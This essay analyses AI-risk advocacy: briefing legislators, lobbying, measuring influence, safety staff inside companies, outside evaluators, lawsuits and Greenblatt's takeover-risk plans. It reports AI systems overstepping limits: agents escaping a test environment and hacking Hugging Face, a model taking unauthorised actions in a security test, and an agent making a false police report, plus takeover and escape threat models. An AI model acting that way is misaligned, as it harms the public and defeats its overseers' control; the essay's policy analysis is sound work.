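Campaigners on AI risk have mostly counted things that come before a policy, such as briefings, signatures and speeches. ControlAI plans to force the government to act by briefing legislators one by one and building public support. Leticia García Martínez has written about briefing more than 70 British lawmakers for the campaign, and later more than 140, so lawmakers will evidently make time for the subject. It's harder to tell what the briefings changed, because lawmakers who accept an invitation may already be curious, just as politicians who meet donors may already agree with them. Burnham's warning in November 2026 came after many of these briefings, but they are only one of many possible influences on it.

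The link between the work and a visible result is more direct in Canada. Samuel Buteau, working alone for ControlAI, assembled a cross-party group of MPs who publicly signed a statement, and parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. Segerie credits the campaign with triggering them. He favours this kind of work and is not a neutral judge, but even if Buteau deserves only part of the credit, one person's work is a small input for that result. Hearings put testimony on the record, but the government can still ignore it.

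The Center for AI Policy also concentrated on legislators, in Washington, until it closed for lack of funding. Segerie thought its strategy was sound and its numbers impressive. He did not know why grantmakers had turned it down and said they may have had good reasons. The closure shows that funders were not convinced, but it does not show that the work had failed. When an organisation closes, its contacts with congressional offices can also be lost, because they belong to individual staff members. Contacts can also be lost when government employees leave. DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities kept 33% of the tested letters when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% when that person had left, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

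The AI Policy Network tracks members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. By mid-2026 its tracker had 40 sitting members, about 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie, who uses the tracker, gives a doubling time of roughly 5.5 months, which can't be right for the whole period. Going from four members to 40 takes a little over three doublings, or about one a year over nearly three and a half years. The faster rate could describe only a recent spurt, which is a weak basis for predicting when a majority of Congress will take the risk seriously.

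Talking also takes little commitment, and Segerie counted only about three members who had gone much further. He mentions Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to make developers have frontier systems evaluated for loss of control before deployment, and Senator Sanders, who has introduced his own bill. The tracker also measures attention regardless of its cause. Segerie concedes that Claude Mythos and the subsequent meeting between Anthropic and the White House may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all the civil society groups combined. If so, a good part of the rise would have happened without any briefings.

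### The opposing effort

Companies have far more lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had ten. By 2025, the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists were working on the EU's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament, and Big Tech's lobbying budgets had reached a record.

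The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models, after a year in which industry had nearly seven in eight of those meetings. The Act might have been stricter without the industry meetings, but the number of meetings can't show whether it would have been.

The finding that money hardly predicted who won in Washington depends on rich groups being on both sides, which is only sometimes true of AI. Campaigners have wealthy allies when the heads of large developers ask for controls, as several did at the United Nations, but may have none on a technical annex or a draft standard. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom worked on the Washington lobbying study, observe that business can get what it wants when nobody opposes it or when its opponents can't contest every issue. One competent outsider may therefore add more on an obscure committee than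 as the tenth expert at a summit.

In the United States, the money also goes into elections, including through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Writing during the 2026 midterm campaign, Segerie mentioned a super PAC with $200 million. He thought that voters who did not want a data centre in their backyard could cancel out the influence that money would buy. People who want stronger action on AI risk have also funded super PACs.

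The number of winning candidates is a bad measure of what this spending achieves, because a committee can win often by backing safe incumbents, whatever its advertisements did, and lose often by picking hard races. Some of the influence also doesn't appear in election results. Kalla and Broockman argue that legislators may court people who have given only to others, in the hope of a donation or to stop one from going to an opponent. By the same logic, a senator who has watched a colleague face an expensive campaign may drop an AI bill before anyone spends money against her.

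### Who gets the credit

Segerie's *The invisible side of AI governance* opens with a list of policy outcomes that he attributes to people working out of public view. A commenter who works closely with French AI policy organisations doubted the successes that the post seemed to credit partly to CeSIA. The commenter wrote that attribution is very hard and that, from the inside, these outcomes did not look like CeSIA's doing. Segerie edited the post to make clear that CeSIA had not been in the vast majority of the rooms involved. He narrowed his concrete claims to a few that outsiders can check now or soon, including the Hiroshima amendments and a section of a UNESCO draft on red lines for AI. A colleague had already suggested to him that outside pressure might have created the conditions that let insiders push at all.

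Attribution is difficult partly because the effects of separate groups need not add up to 100%. Suppose a minister acts only if she hears the same advice from a think tank and from the press. She would not act if either were missing, so each can truthfully claim the whole result, and their claims add up to 200%. If instead either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither has a counterfactual effect, although together they caused the result. Policy work on AI often resembles one of these cases. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Segerie quotes, says that attribution is difficult partly because several groups give independent testimony that adds up to something credible. A funder who supports five such groups can sensibly ask what they achieved together, but asking each for its own share encourages them to make one up.

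The commenter's other, more troubling objection is that private work lacks the correction that critics give public work. A bad open letter embarrasses the people who signed it, but nobody outside sees a bad memo, so no reputation suffers. In an executive where three or four people matter, one clumsy organisation could lose everyone else their access without anybody learning why. The commenter also thought that trusted advisers are under pressure not to raise anything unwelcome, and so end up slowing things down. The proposed remedy was for private advisers to tell officials openly what they believe and why, so that officials' trust rests on the quality of the reasoning.

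That would help with honesty, but officials are a poor source of the missing criticism because an official who finds a memo useless will usually just stop replying.

### Measuring the work anyway

The easiest safeguard is a written forecast. Suppose an organisation wants a ministry to ask developers how they use their most capable models internally. Before the first meeting, it writes down the chance that the ministry will do this within two years without its help, say 10%, and the chance with its help, say 25%. People with no stake in the project should supply the 10%, because a low baseline makes the organisation's effect look larger. The forecast has to come first because it is hard to judge afterwards what one would have predicted. The experts whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed expected a gap of 11 points between existing and new letters, but the actual gap was 55, and many of them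 would no doubt have found that obvious if they had seen the result beforehand.

One success is weak evidence of influence. Over ten such requests, an organisation with no influence would expect one success, and an organisation whose forecasts were right would expect two or three. If the requests are independent, the first would get three or more successes about 7% of the time and the second about 47% of the time. Three or more successes would therefore be decent evidence of influence, but a single success reported without the nine other attempts would be nearly worthless as evidence.

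When the goal is a document, an organisation can trace whether its text was adopted. It keeps its dated memo, the official drafts from before and after it, and the final version, and checks whether anyone else had proposed the same wording. Segerie uses a similar method as one of his main measures, counting citations of CeSIA's recommendations in official documents that will change policy. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable, so a high count may show that the adviser has adapted to the ministry. A better count would include only passages the ministry had previously been unwilling to use. It would also track their effect after publication, because a new question on a form, for example, changes nothing if companies answer it with public relations.

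Confidential memos don't rule this out. Segerie offers private proof of some claims he can't make in public. A funder could make that routine by having an independent reviewer read the files each year. The reviewer could also read the memos that had no effect, which would supply some of the missing criticism.

Interviews with the recipients can reveal things that documents leave out, such as what the official intended to do beforehand and who else had raised the matter. Someone other than the adviser should conduct them, because officials may overstate the adviser's influence out of politeness. Hjort and colleagues took two precautions that are worth copying. Their interviewers did not know who had received the information, and they questioned tax officials separately from the mayors, who had more reason to please. An interviewer on AI policy can also ask an official to name the influences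 on a decision before mentioning any organisation, and then put the same question to a colleague. Years after the city trials, staff who remembered the result had it right in 14 cases out of 15, but a result is easier to remember than the reasons for changing one's mind.

An organisation that briefs hundreds of legislators could approach them in random order and compare the public statements of those it has invited with the statements of those still on the waiting list. With 140 in each group, a rise from 5% to 15% in the share who speak about loss of control would be distinguishable from chance, but a rise from 5% to 8% would not. Legislators also talk to each other, which would make the comparison less reliable. The method is no use to someone who advises only four people in a president's office.

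An organisation that accepts Dafoe's account of preparation can always find a reason to keep engaging governments for another year. A stopping rule set at the outset prevents this. The rule should specify a date, the results that would justify continuing, and a person outside the organisation who will judge those results.

An organisation can use evidence from ordinary policy to decide how long to keep trying. Brazilian towns adopted a cheap measure within 15 to 24 months, so two years is a fair trial for adding a question to a form. Most of the Washington campaigns had changed nothing after four years, so an organisation that wants a statute and quits after one year has learned very little. Meanwhile, it can look for signs of more than courtesy, such as officials asking for help unprompted, sharing an unpublished draft, or defending the proposal to a colleague who dislikes it. If a year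 of work with three ministries brings none of these, the organisation should change the request or pass its contacts to someone else. It should stop sooner if its actions lead officials to refuse meetings with other groups, and it should tell those groups what happened.

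## What can be achieved through companies and other non-state actors

An organisation that has made no progress with government ministries can take its request to a frontier developer's executives, safety staff or wider workforce. Outside evaluators, investors, insurers, judges and the public can also put pressure on a company. Some of these routes need much less political will than a new law, but most are less effective when the request would require a company to fall behind its rivals.

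### Company leaders

A chief executive can stop a training run or hold back a model without waiting for a law. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

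Decisions like these slow a company down in a race, so they are better evidence of seriousness than a speech. But the training pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

Outsiders usually reach executives through people the executives already listen to, including rivals. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that AI's growing ability to build its own successors, combined with attacks like the one on Hugging Face, could cause far worse harm within months. He proposed that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*, Sam Altman of OpenAI echoed the call within hours and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

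Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic could arrange alone. He also wanted the industry to cooperate on the pace of development, but he has made much less progress on that. He has long worried that such cooperation could break antitrust law, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean news report. Eight days after the essay appeared, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over the calls to slow down. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, and that the state-run China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

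Company leaders tend to attach conditions to their offers to slow down. In June, Anthropic said that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A company that slows down alone bears all the losses, while everyone shares the benefit. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that companies also don't know what their rivals would do in a crisis. In experimental games about climate change, players who don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing, even when all of them would prefer to cooperate.

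This helps explain why Anthropic dropped the best-known pledge to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for increasingly dangerous models, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 removed that commitment. Semafor reported that under the new terms, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes a similar clause, which lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. He likes the openness of such a rule but points out that it can only loosen the commitment.

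A rival can also undo a company's refusal by making its own deal. When Anthropic would not accept the US Defense Department's terms for using its models, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the talks collapsing, according to Hvylya. OpenAI argued that keeping its models in the cloud ruled out autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it as inadequate, because a model in a distant data centre can still make battlefield decisions. Earlier that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed solidarity with Anthropic's position on such weapons.

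### Ten people inside an indifferent company

Some developers' executives will be impossible to persuade. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asks what could still be done at such a company. Redwood studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems from causing harm. He thinks that much AI safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a comfortable lead, and that people should plan more for worse cases.

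He sorts companies by how cautious they are willing to be. A very careful one might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, but he doubts that competition will allow this. Other companies may be fairly reasonable but rushed. The company in his scenario is rushed, bad at safety and unwilling to try hard. It sometimes talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment (its systems pursuing aims their developers never intended) seriously, although ten of its employees do.

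These ten people have very little authority. Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many startups, lets people carry out their own ideas, and that it will tolerate the ten as long as this is easier than firing them. Their work therefore has to use few resources and can't make anyone else's job harder, or their colleagues will get it reversed. He sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. They could use it to collect concrete evidence of danger, introduce modest safety measures, or do research that makes later systems more trustworthy.

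This makes safety staff particularly valuable when political will is low. A licensing law needs a legislative majority and a voluntary pause needs a chief executive willing to fall behind competitors, but the ten staff need only to be left alone. If an incident later makes officials or executives more willing to act, they can use the evidence the ten have collected.

Shlegeris compares having ten careful employees at a careless company with having none. The first few can do things that nobody there would otherwise do, whereas one more at a company that already has hundreds adds much less. Depending on people's skills, he usually advises them not to leave a developer that has very few safety staff. He excludes Anthropic from this advice because many people there would already try to put reasonable measures in place. By this reasoning, someone choosing between employers might do more good at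 the one with the worse reputation.

People outside the company can also help. They will far outnumber the ten insiders, and they can develop methods that the insiders don't have time to invent but could adopt with little effort. Shlegeris even suggests that if the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies should perhaps prioritise research that the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own systems.

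The commenters on the essay were more doubtful. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, though he later accepted that the ten could check records of internal AI use after the fact. He thought they would probably get 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but that this was still enough for useful work. Another pointed out that OpenAI had promised a safety team 20% of a stock of computing power and then withdrawn it. A company could also keep the ten away from its most sensitive projects, or stop hiring such people once they became a nuisance. A defender of the scenario accepted that some of the ten would need political skills unusual among safety researchers.

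Shlegeris presents the scenario as a case to plan for and gives no data on what such groups have achieved. The argument for it is that the ten people need little from anyone else. But they keep their positions by not getting in the way, so they cannot stop a launch, and their work cannot replace regulation.

### Employees acting together

Developers compete for skilled staff, so a large group of employees can ask for more than a few acting alone. Leung noted that protests at Google, Amazon and Microsoft had led those companies to respond by 2018. In 2026 employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that September that OpenAI was rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears from employees and others. This is fairly good evidence that staff opinion influences companies,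 though it doesn't separate the effect of any letter from that of the hacking incidents. Signing a letter doesn't withdraw any labour, so employees would have more power if they agreed in advance which work they would refuse to do.

Resigning in public is the other familiar tactic. In September a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic answered that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as setting out when to slow development. Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from that policy seven months earlier. Coxon's resignation drew attention to the danger, but it also removed a worried person from the company. On Shlegeris's reasoning, that loss is small at Anthropic but would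 be large at a company with only ten such people.

### Outside evaluators

A government that wants to control how a company uses AI internally often lacks the information to do so, and outside evaluators can supply some of it. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and testers who see only the model can't judge those risks. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from the work it recommends.

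In September, Anthropic promised to give evaluators access, and on 15 October it announced the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted.

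These terms came out of bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals that included private interviews with staff. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, still needs the company's approval to publish.

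Altman had pledged to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

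Both companies still choose who evaluates them. METR can report that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic would decide what to do about it unless a government stepped in.

Rivals could also evaluate each other. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Early in 2026 they worked on a legally binding version, which would have given each company access to the other's released commercial models and barred it from keeping the other's data. The Information's source did not know whether they had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both companies declined to comment (AzerNEWS, *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*). *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the two "nearly agreed",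 which suggests, but does not establish, that the deal fell through. Even if signed, it would not have covered the unreleased models that caused the trouble in July.

### Investors and insurers

Investors can refuse to fund a reckless company, and shareholders can question its management. The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The day before, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking, which had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, by 24 November. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering still raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company's valuation had been $965 billion in June, when it called for a conditional slowdown. Some investors may have stayed away because of the risk, but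 enough others bought shares. Those who bought may not have expected the slowdown to happen.

A company that goes public must describe its risks to investors. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its insurance might not cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Sostav's *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого ИИ*, a Russian trade report.

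An insurer can demand precautions before it agrees to cover a company, much as a fire insurer can insist on sprinklers. This works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough for the insurer to pay, and loss of control over an AI system is too rare and too large. A company that dislikes the insurer's conditions can also go without cover unless the law requires it. Insurers may do more to prevent everyday harms, such as an AI agent breaking into a customer's database, and some of those precautions would also help with worse incidents.

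### Courts

Courts are part of the state, but a private group can sue without persuading any official to take up its case. A judge can order a company to stop a practice or pay for harm it has caused. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute about unfair business practices. It cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Sostav, the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing models more advanced than their current best, and from letting AI create more advanced models autonomously.

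If a judge granted this, it would be a stronger restriction than the one the US government placed on Fable 5. But the accusations are unproven, the plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that a consumer protection statute reaches that far, and the companies can appeal.

Lawsuits have had more success with harm that has already happened to identifiable people. Anthropic settled a copyright case after a judge let authors sue as a class. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that this step does not show whether the claims are strong, but it dramatically raises what a company could have to pay if it loses. Families have sued over violence that they blame on chatbots, and Axios (2026) suggests that such cases could push Congress to pass safety standards before judges create them through rulings. Florida has become the first state to sue OpenAI and wants to hold Altman personally liable, according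 to the Generative AI Newsletter. These cases give companies a reason to prevent harms that could lead to lawsuits, but courts have much less basis for acting on a danger that has not yet injured anyone.

### Customers and voters

Customers can leave a company they consider reckless, but they mostly choose an AI model for what it can do. Some don't want more caution, such as the subscribers who sued over the calls for a slowdown. People have had a more direct effect by opposing new data centres near their homes, which developers need for training. Fortune (2026) describes the public's overwhelmingly negative view of AI as a factor in this opposition across the United States.

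Voters influence companies through the officials they elect, so this route still depends on governments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* described the November 2026 midterms as favouring candidates who backed AI regulation, but the Center campaigns on AI risk, and candidates can win for many other reasons. A political network with more than $100 million opposed those candidates, according to the Center's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was one of the network's main backers.

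### Why companies ask for rules, and how the routes combine

OpenAI as a company has asked for regulation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that the two rivals lobbied the Trump administration to ensure its rules would also apply to competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. In September OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI (Rai 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Anthropic has given legislators a draft bill that would allow restrictions on a model that posed a foreseeable and immediate threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage.

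David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calls Anthropic's approach "regulatory capture", meaning rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily follow them. The rules could still be worth having even if he is right about the motive. An official who receives draft rules from an AI company should check which requirements would hurt small competitors without reducing the danger.

The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that AI companies face the fiercest pressure from one another, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have arrived later without the rivalry between those two companies. If so, American rules alone could relieve much of the pressure, even though the companies often blame China for the race.

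The prospect of regulation also makes voluntary caution cheaper. Suppose that giving outside evaluators access costs a developer $20 million a year and its rivals pay nothing. If no law is coming, the developer bears this disadvantage for as long as it keeps the evaluators. If it expects a law in two years that imposes the same cost on everyone, the disadvantage totals $40 million, and its staff will already know how to comply. Voluntary practice also helps the government, because officials can copy a procedure that companies have tried instead of inventing one.

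In DNA synthesis, Leung's example, companies had working screening procedures before the US government had a policy. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US health department issued similar guidance in 2010. Both the protocol and the guidance were voluntary, so a malicious buyer could still look for a company that skipped the checks. Screening an order is also cheap and quick compared with delaying a frontier model, so the case is weak evidence of whether companies would act first when doing so would lose them their position in the market.

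The recent agreements with evaluators show how an official text can weaken a voluntary promise. Amodei and Altman made their pledges on 12 September, and by the end of the month both companies had signed a White House accord that called for outside auditors or evaluators, which was an easier standard for OpenAI to meet. When OpenAI announced its four partners in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Anyone advising officials on such a text should try to get the companies' most demanding promise into it, in this case access equal to an employee's, while the companies are still repeating it in public.

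## Estimating when engagement is worth more than the alternatives

A think tank with money for one more employee could have her work with a ministry or with an AI developer's safety staff. Either might reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the think tank needs to judge which would reduce it more. Nobody can measure that directly, but it helps to split the question into parts and guess at each one separately.

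The calculation begins with how much the work changes the probability of a better regime, meaning a better set of rules and practices for developing AI. Multiply this by the amount of risk that the regime would remove, and by the chance that the regime lasts long enough to remove it. Then subtract the harm that the work might do, and divide by the cost:

value per unit of cost = (Δp × Δr × L − H) ÷ C

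Δp is the counterfactual change in probability, Δr is the risk removed and L is the chance that the regime lasts. H is the expected harm, which is the chance that the work backfires multiplied by the damage if it does. C is the money or staff time spent.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Estimating Δr requires specifying the better and worse regimes. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist of Redwood Research (where Shlegeris also works), describes five situations in descending order of political will. For each plan, he estimates takeover risk, the chance that AI systems seize control from people.

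| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | About 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for American developers | One to three years | Between A and C |
| C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months | Between B and D |
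| D | A small team inside the company, with a limited share of its computing power | Very little | About 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | About 75% |

Segerie sees Plan D as roughly today's world, and it resembles Shlegeris's scenario of ten careful employees. Under Plan C, the company would use its lead to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over further work, perhaps in a makeshift way.

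In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow down. It describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Greenblatt worked on the scenario, and Segerie reports that Greenblatt's later estimates put takeover risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk by about 26 percentage points, compared with 38 under the earlier estimates.

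These are one forecaster's judgements. Greenblatt has a good record, having come second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But a contest about one year's developments can't test how well someone can forecast a takeover. The estimates also leave out misuse, war between states and the concentration of power, any of which a government programme could make better or worse.

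### A worked example

Suppose a programme of engagement moves 0.1 percentage points of probability, or one chance in a thousand, from Plan D to Plan A. On the first figures, this reduces takeover risk by 0.1% of 38 points, or 0.038 percentage points, which is about one chance in 2,600 of preventing a takeover. On the later figure for Plan A, the reduction is 0.026 percentage points, or about one chance in 3,800.

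Suppose a second programme, at the same cost, works on a developer's leaders and moves probability from Plan D to Plan C. If the risk under Plan C is 30%, each 0.1 points of probability it moves removes 0.015 points of risk. The second programme has to move 0.038 ÷ 0.015, or about 2.5 times as much probability, to remove as much risk as the first. In general, this break-even ratio is the gap in risk between D and A divided by the gap between D and C.

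| Assumed risk under Plan C | Risk removed by moving 0.1 points from D to C | Break-even ratio if Plan A carries 7% | Break-even ratio if Plan A carries 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.025 points | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.015 points | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 0.005 points | 7.6 | 5.2 |

If the company programme costs half as much, it needs to change the probability by only half as much. The 1.0 in the top row is somewhat suspect, because it implies that a few months of safety work by one company is nearly as good as ten years under an international agreement. Someone who accepts the higher risk estimate for Plan A should probably raise the estimate for Plan C as well.

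On most of these assumptions, a given shift in probability is worth more when it leads to Plan A. Yet Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, and he emphasises the role of company staff and leaders. This makes sense if Plan A is much harder to bring about, since the company programme needs to be only a few times more effective at shifting probability to match the government programme. People can also make a plan safer without moving the world to a different one. If there is a 50% chance that the world ends up in Plan D, a technique that cuts the risk there from 45% to 44.9% lowers overall risk by 0.05 percentage points, more than the government programme does in the example.

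Officials can also make Plan D safer, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents. Segerie points out that people can push gradually for more political will and that each step brings some benefit, so a government programme doesn't have to produce a treaty to be worthwhile.

Moving 0.1 points of probability from Plan E to Plan D removes 0.030 points of risk, which falls between the two estimates for moving from Plan D to Plan A. Getting a few careful people into a company that has none may therefore be worth about as much, per unit of probability, as an international agreement, and it is probably much easier.

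All of this depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI trustworthy. If it is easy, Plan D is fairly safe and a better regime removes little risk. If nobody can do it even in ten years, Plan A would also help little unless the pause continues. Mowshowitz makes this point about Plan A, which makes sense only if the problem is hard enough to justify an agreement but can be solved before the agreement collapses.

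### How long a better regime lasts

Arms control agreements often end early. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, someone writing as a member of the AI 2040 team put the chance that their scenario's agreement would dissolve or become badly degraded by 2040 at about 50%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a similar figure from the team's analysis, 48% within ten years.

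If L is one half, the programme in the example removes 0.019 points of risk using the first figures and 0.013 using the later one. With Plan C at 30%, the break-even ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.3. But company promises don't last either (Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause), so the company programme needs its own discount. That discount may be smaller because a company would have to keep its promise under Plan C for only two to nine months, but breaking it would be most profitable during those months.

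Analysts can easily discount twice for the chance that an agreement collapses. Greenblatt's 7% seems to describe a world that gets the full ten years, and Segerie says that it requires a near-ideal Plan A, so it makes sense to multiply the benefit calculated from that figure by the chance that the agreement lasts. But the 19% may already include the worlds in which the agreement fails. For example, if half of all agreements last and leave a 7% risk, while the other half collapse and leave a 31% risk, the average risk is 19%. Greenblatt may not have reached his number this way, but anyone who halves the benefit again without checking could underestimate the programme's value by half.

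Multiplying by L also assumes that a failed agreement achieves nothing. It could leave the world better off, by giving researchers several more years to work on safety, or worse off, if the race then resumed at a much faster pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this could happen because computing power would keep accumulating during the agreement. His team proposes destroying the computing power added since the agreement began.

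A more careful estimate therefore drops L and uses separate figures for the risk if the agreement lasts and the risk if it collapses. Suppose the agreement has an even chance of lasting, and the risk is 7% if it lasts and 45% without an agreement. If the risk after a collapse is 35%, moving 0.1 percentage points of probability to Plan A reduces the risk by 0.024 percentage points. If the collapse sets off a faster race and the risk is 55%, the same shift reduces it by 0.014 percentage points.

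### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Segerie thinks more people should work on changing what officials believe, mainly because companies and governments aren't using the safety measures they already know about, so new ideas would mostly go unused. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, gives its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that adopted the best practices in the industry would score 59%. No law requires DNA synthesis screening, even though it is cheap and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it.

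He wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs he thinks will determine how much political will there is. He thinks persuading one president is not enough. He describes stages that each of these people has to pass through, starting with a serious conversation about the risk. He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached even that stage, though the people he meets are not a representative sample.

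The gap between 35% and 59% is good evidence that companies could do more without any new research. But a developer's executives could close most of that gap now, so it doesn't show that governments are the ones to persuade. Segerie replies that competition stops companies from adopting these practices, so somebody has to enforce them. This is more convincing for costly measures, such as delaying a release, than for cheap ones, such as reporting incidents. Even the best combination of current practices scores well short of full marks, so researchers still have plenty to do.

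Segerie also criticises Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed, when advocates could increase it. Friedman has nearly the opposite complaint about AI 2040, that a scenario can't test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy depends on. Both criticisms concern Δp in the formula. Segerie is right that Δp can be above zero, but a large Δr doesn't show how large Δp is.

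The 0.1-point shift in the example was only an assumption, and the true figure could easily be ten or a hundred times smaller. One way to check it is to compare it with the total chance of success. According to 80,000 Hours, the team behind the scenario puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, while Friedman gives a range of 3–15% for individual team members. Segerie cites an estimate that about 500 people work in AI safety governance. Even if they were responsible for the whole 5%, each would contribute 0.01 points on average, so it would take ten people to produce the shift in the example. At 20%, it would take two or three. Some of the chance must come from incidents, elections and the companies themselves, so the average contribution is probably lower, although an unusually well-placed person could contribute much more.

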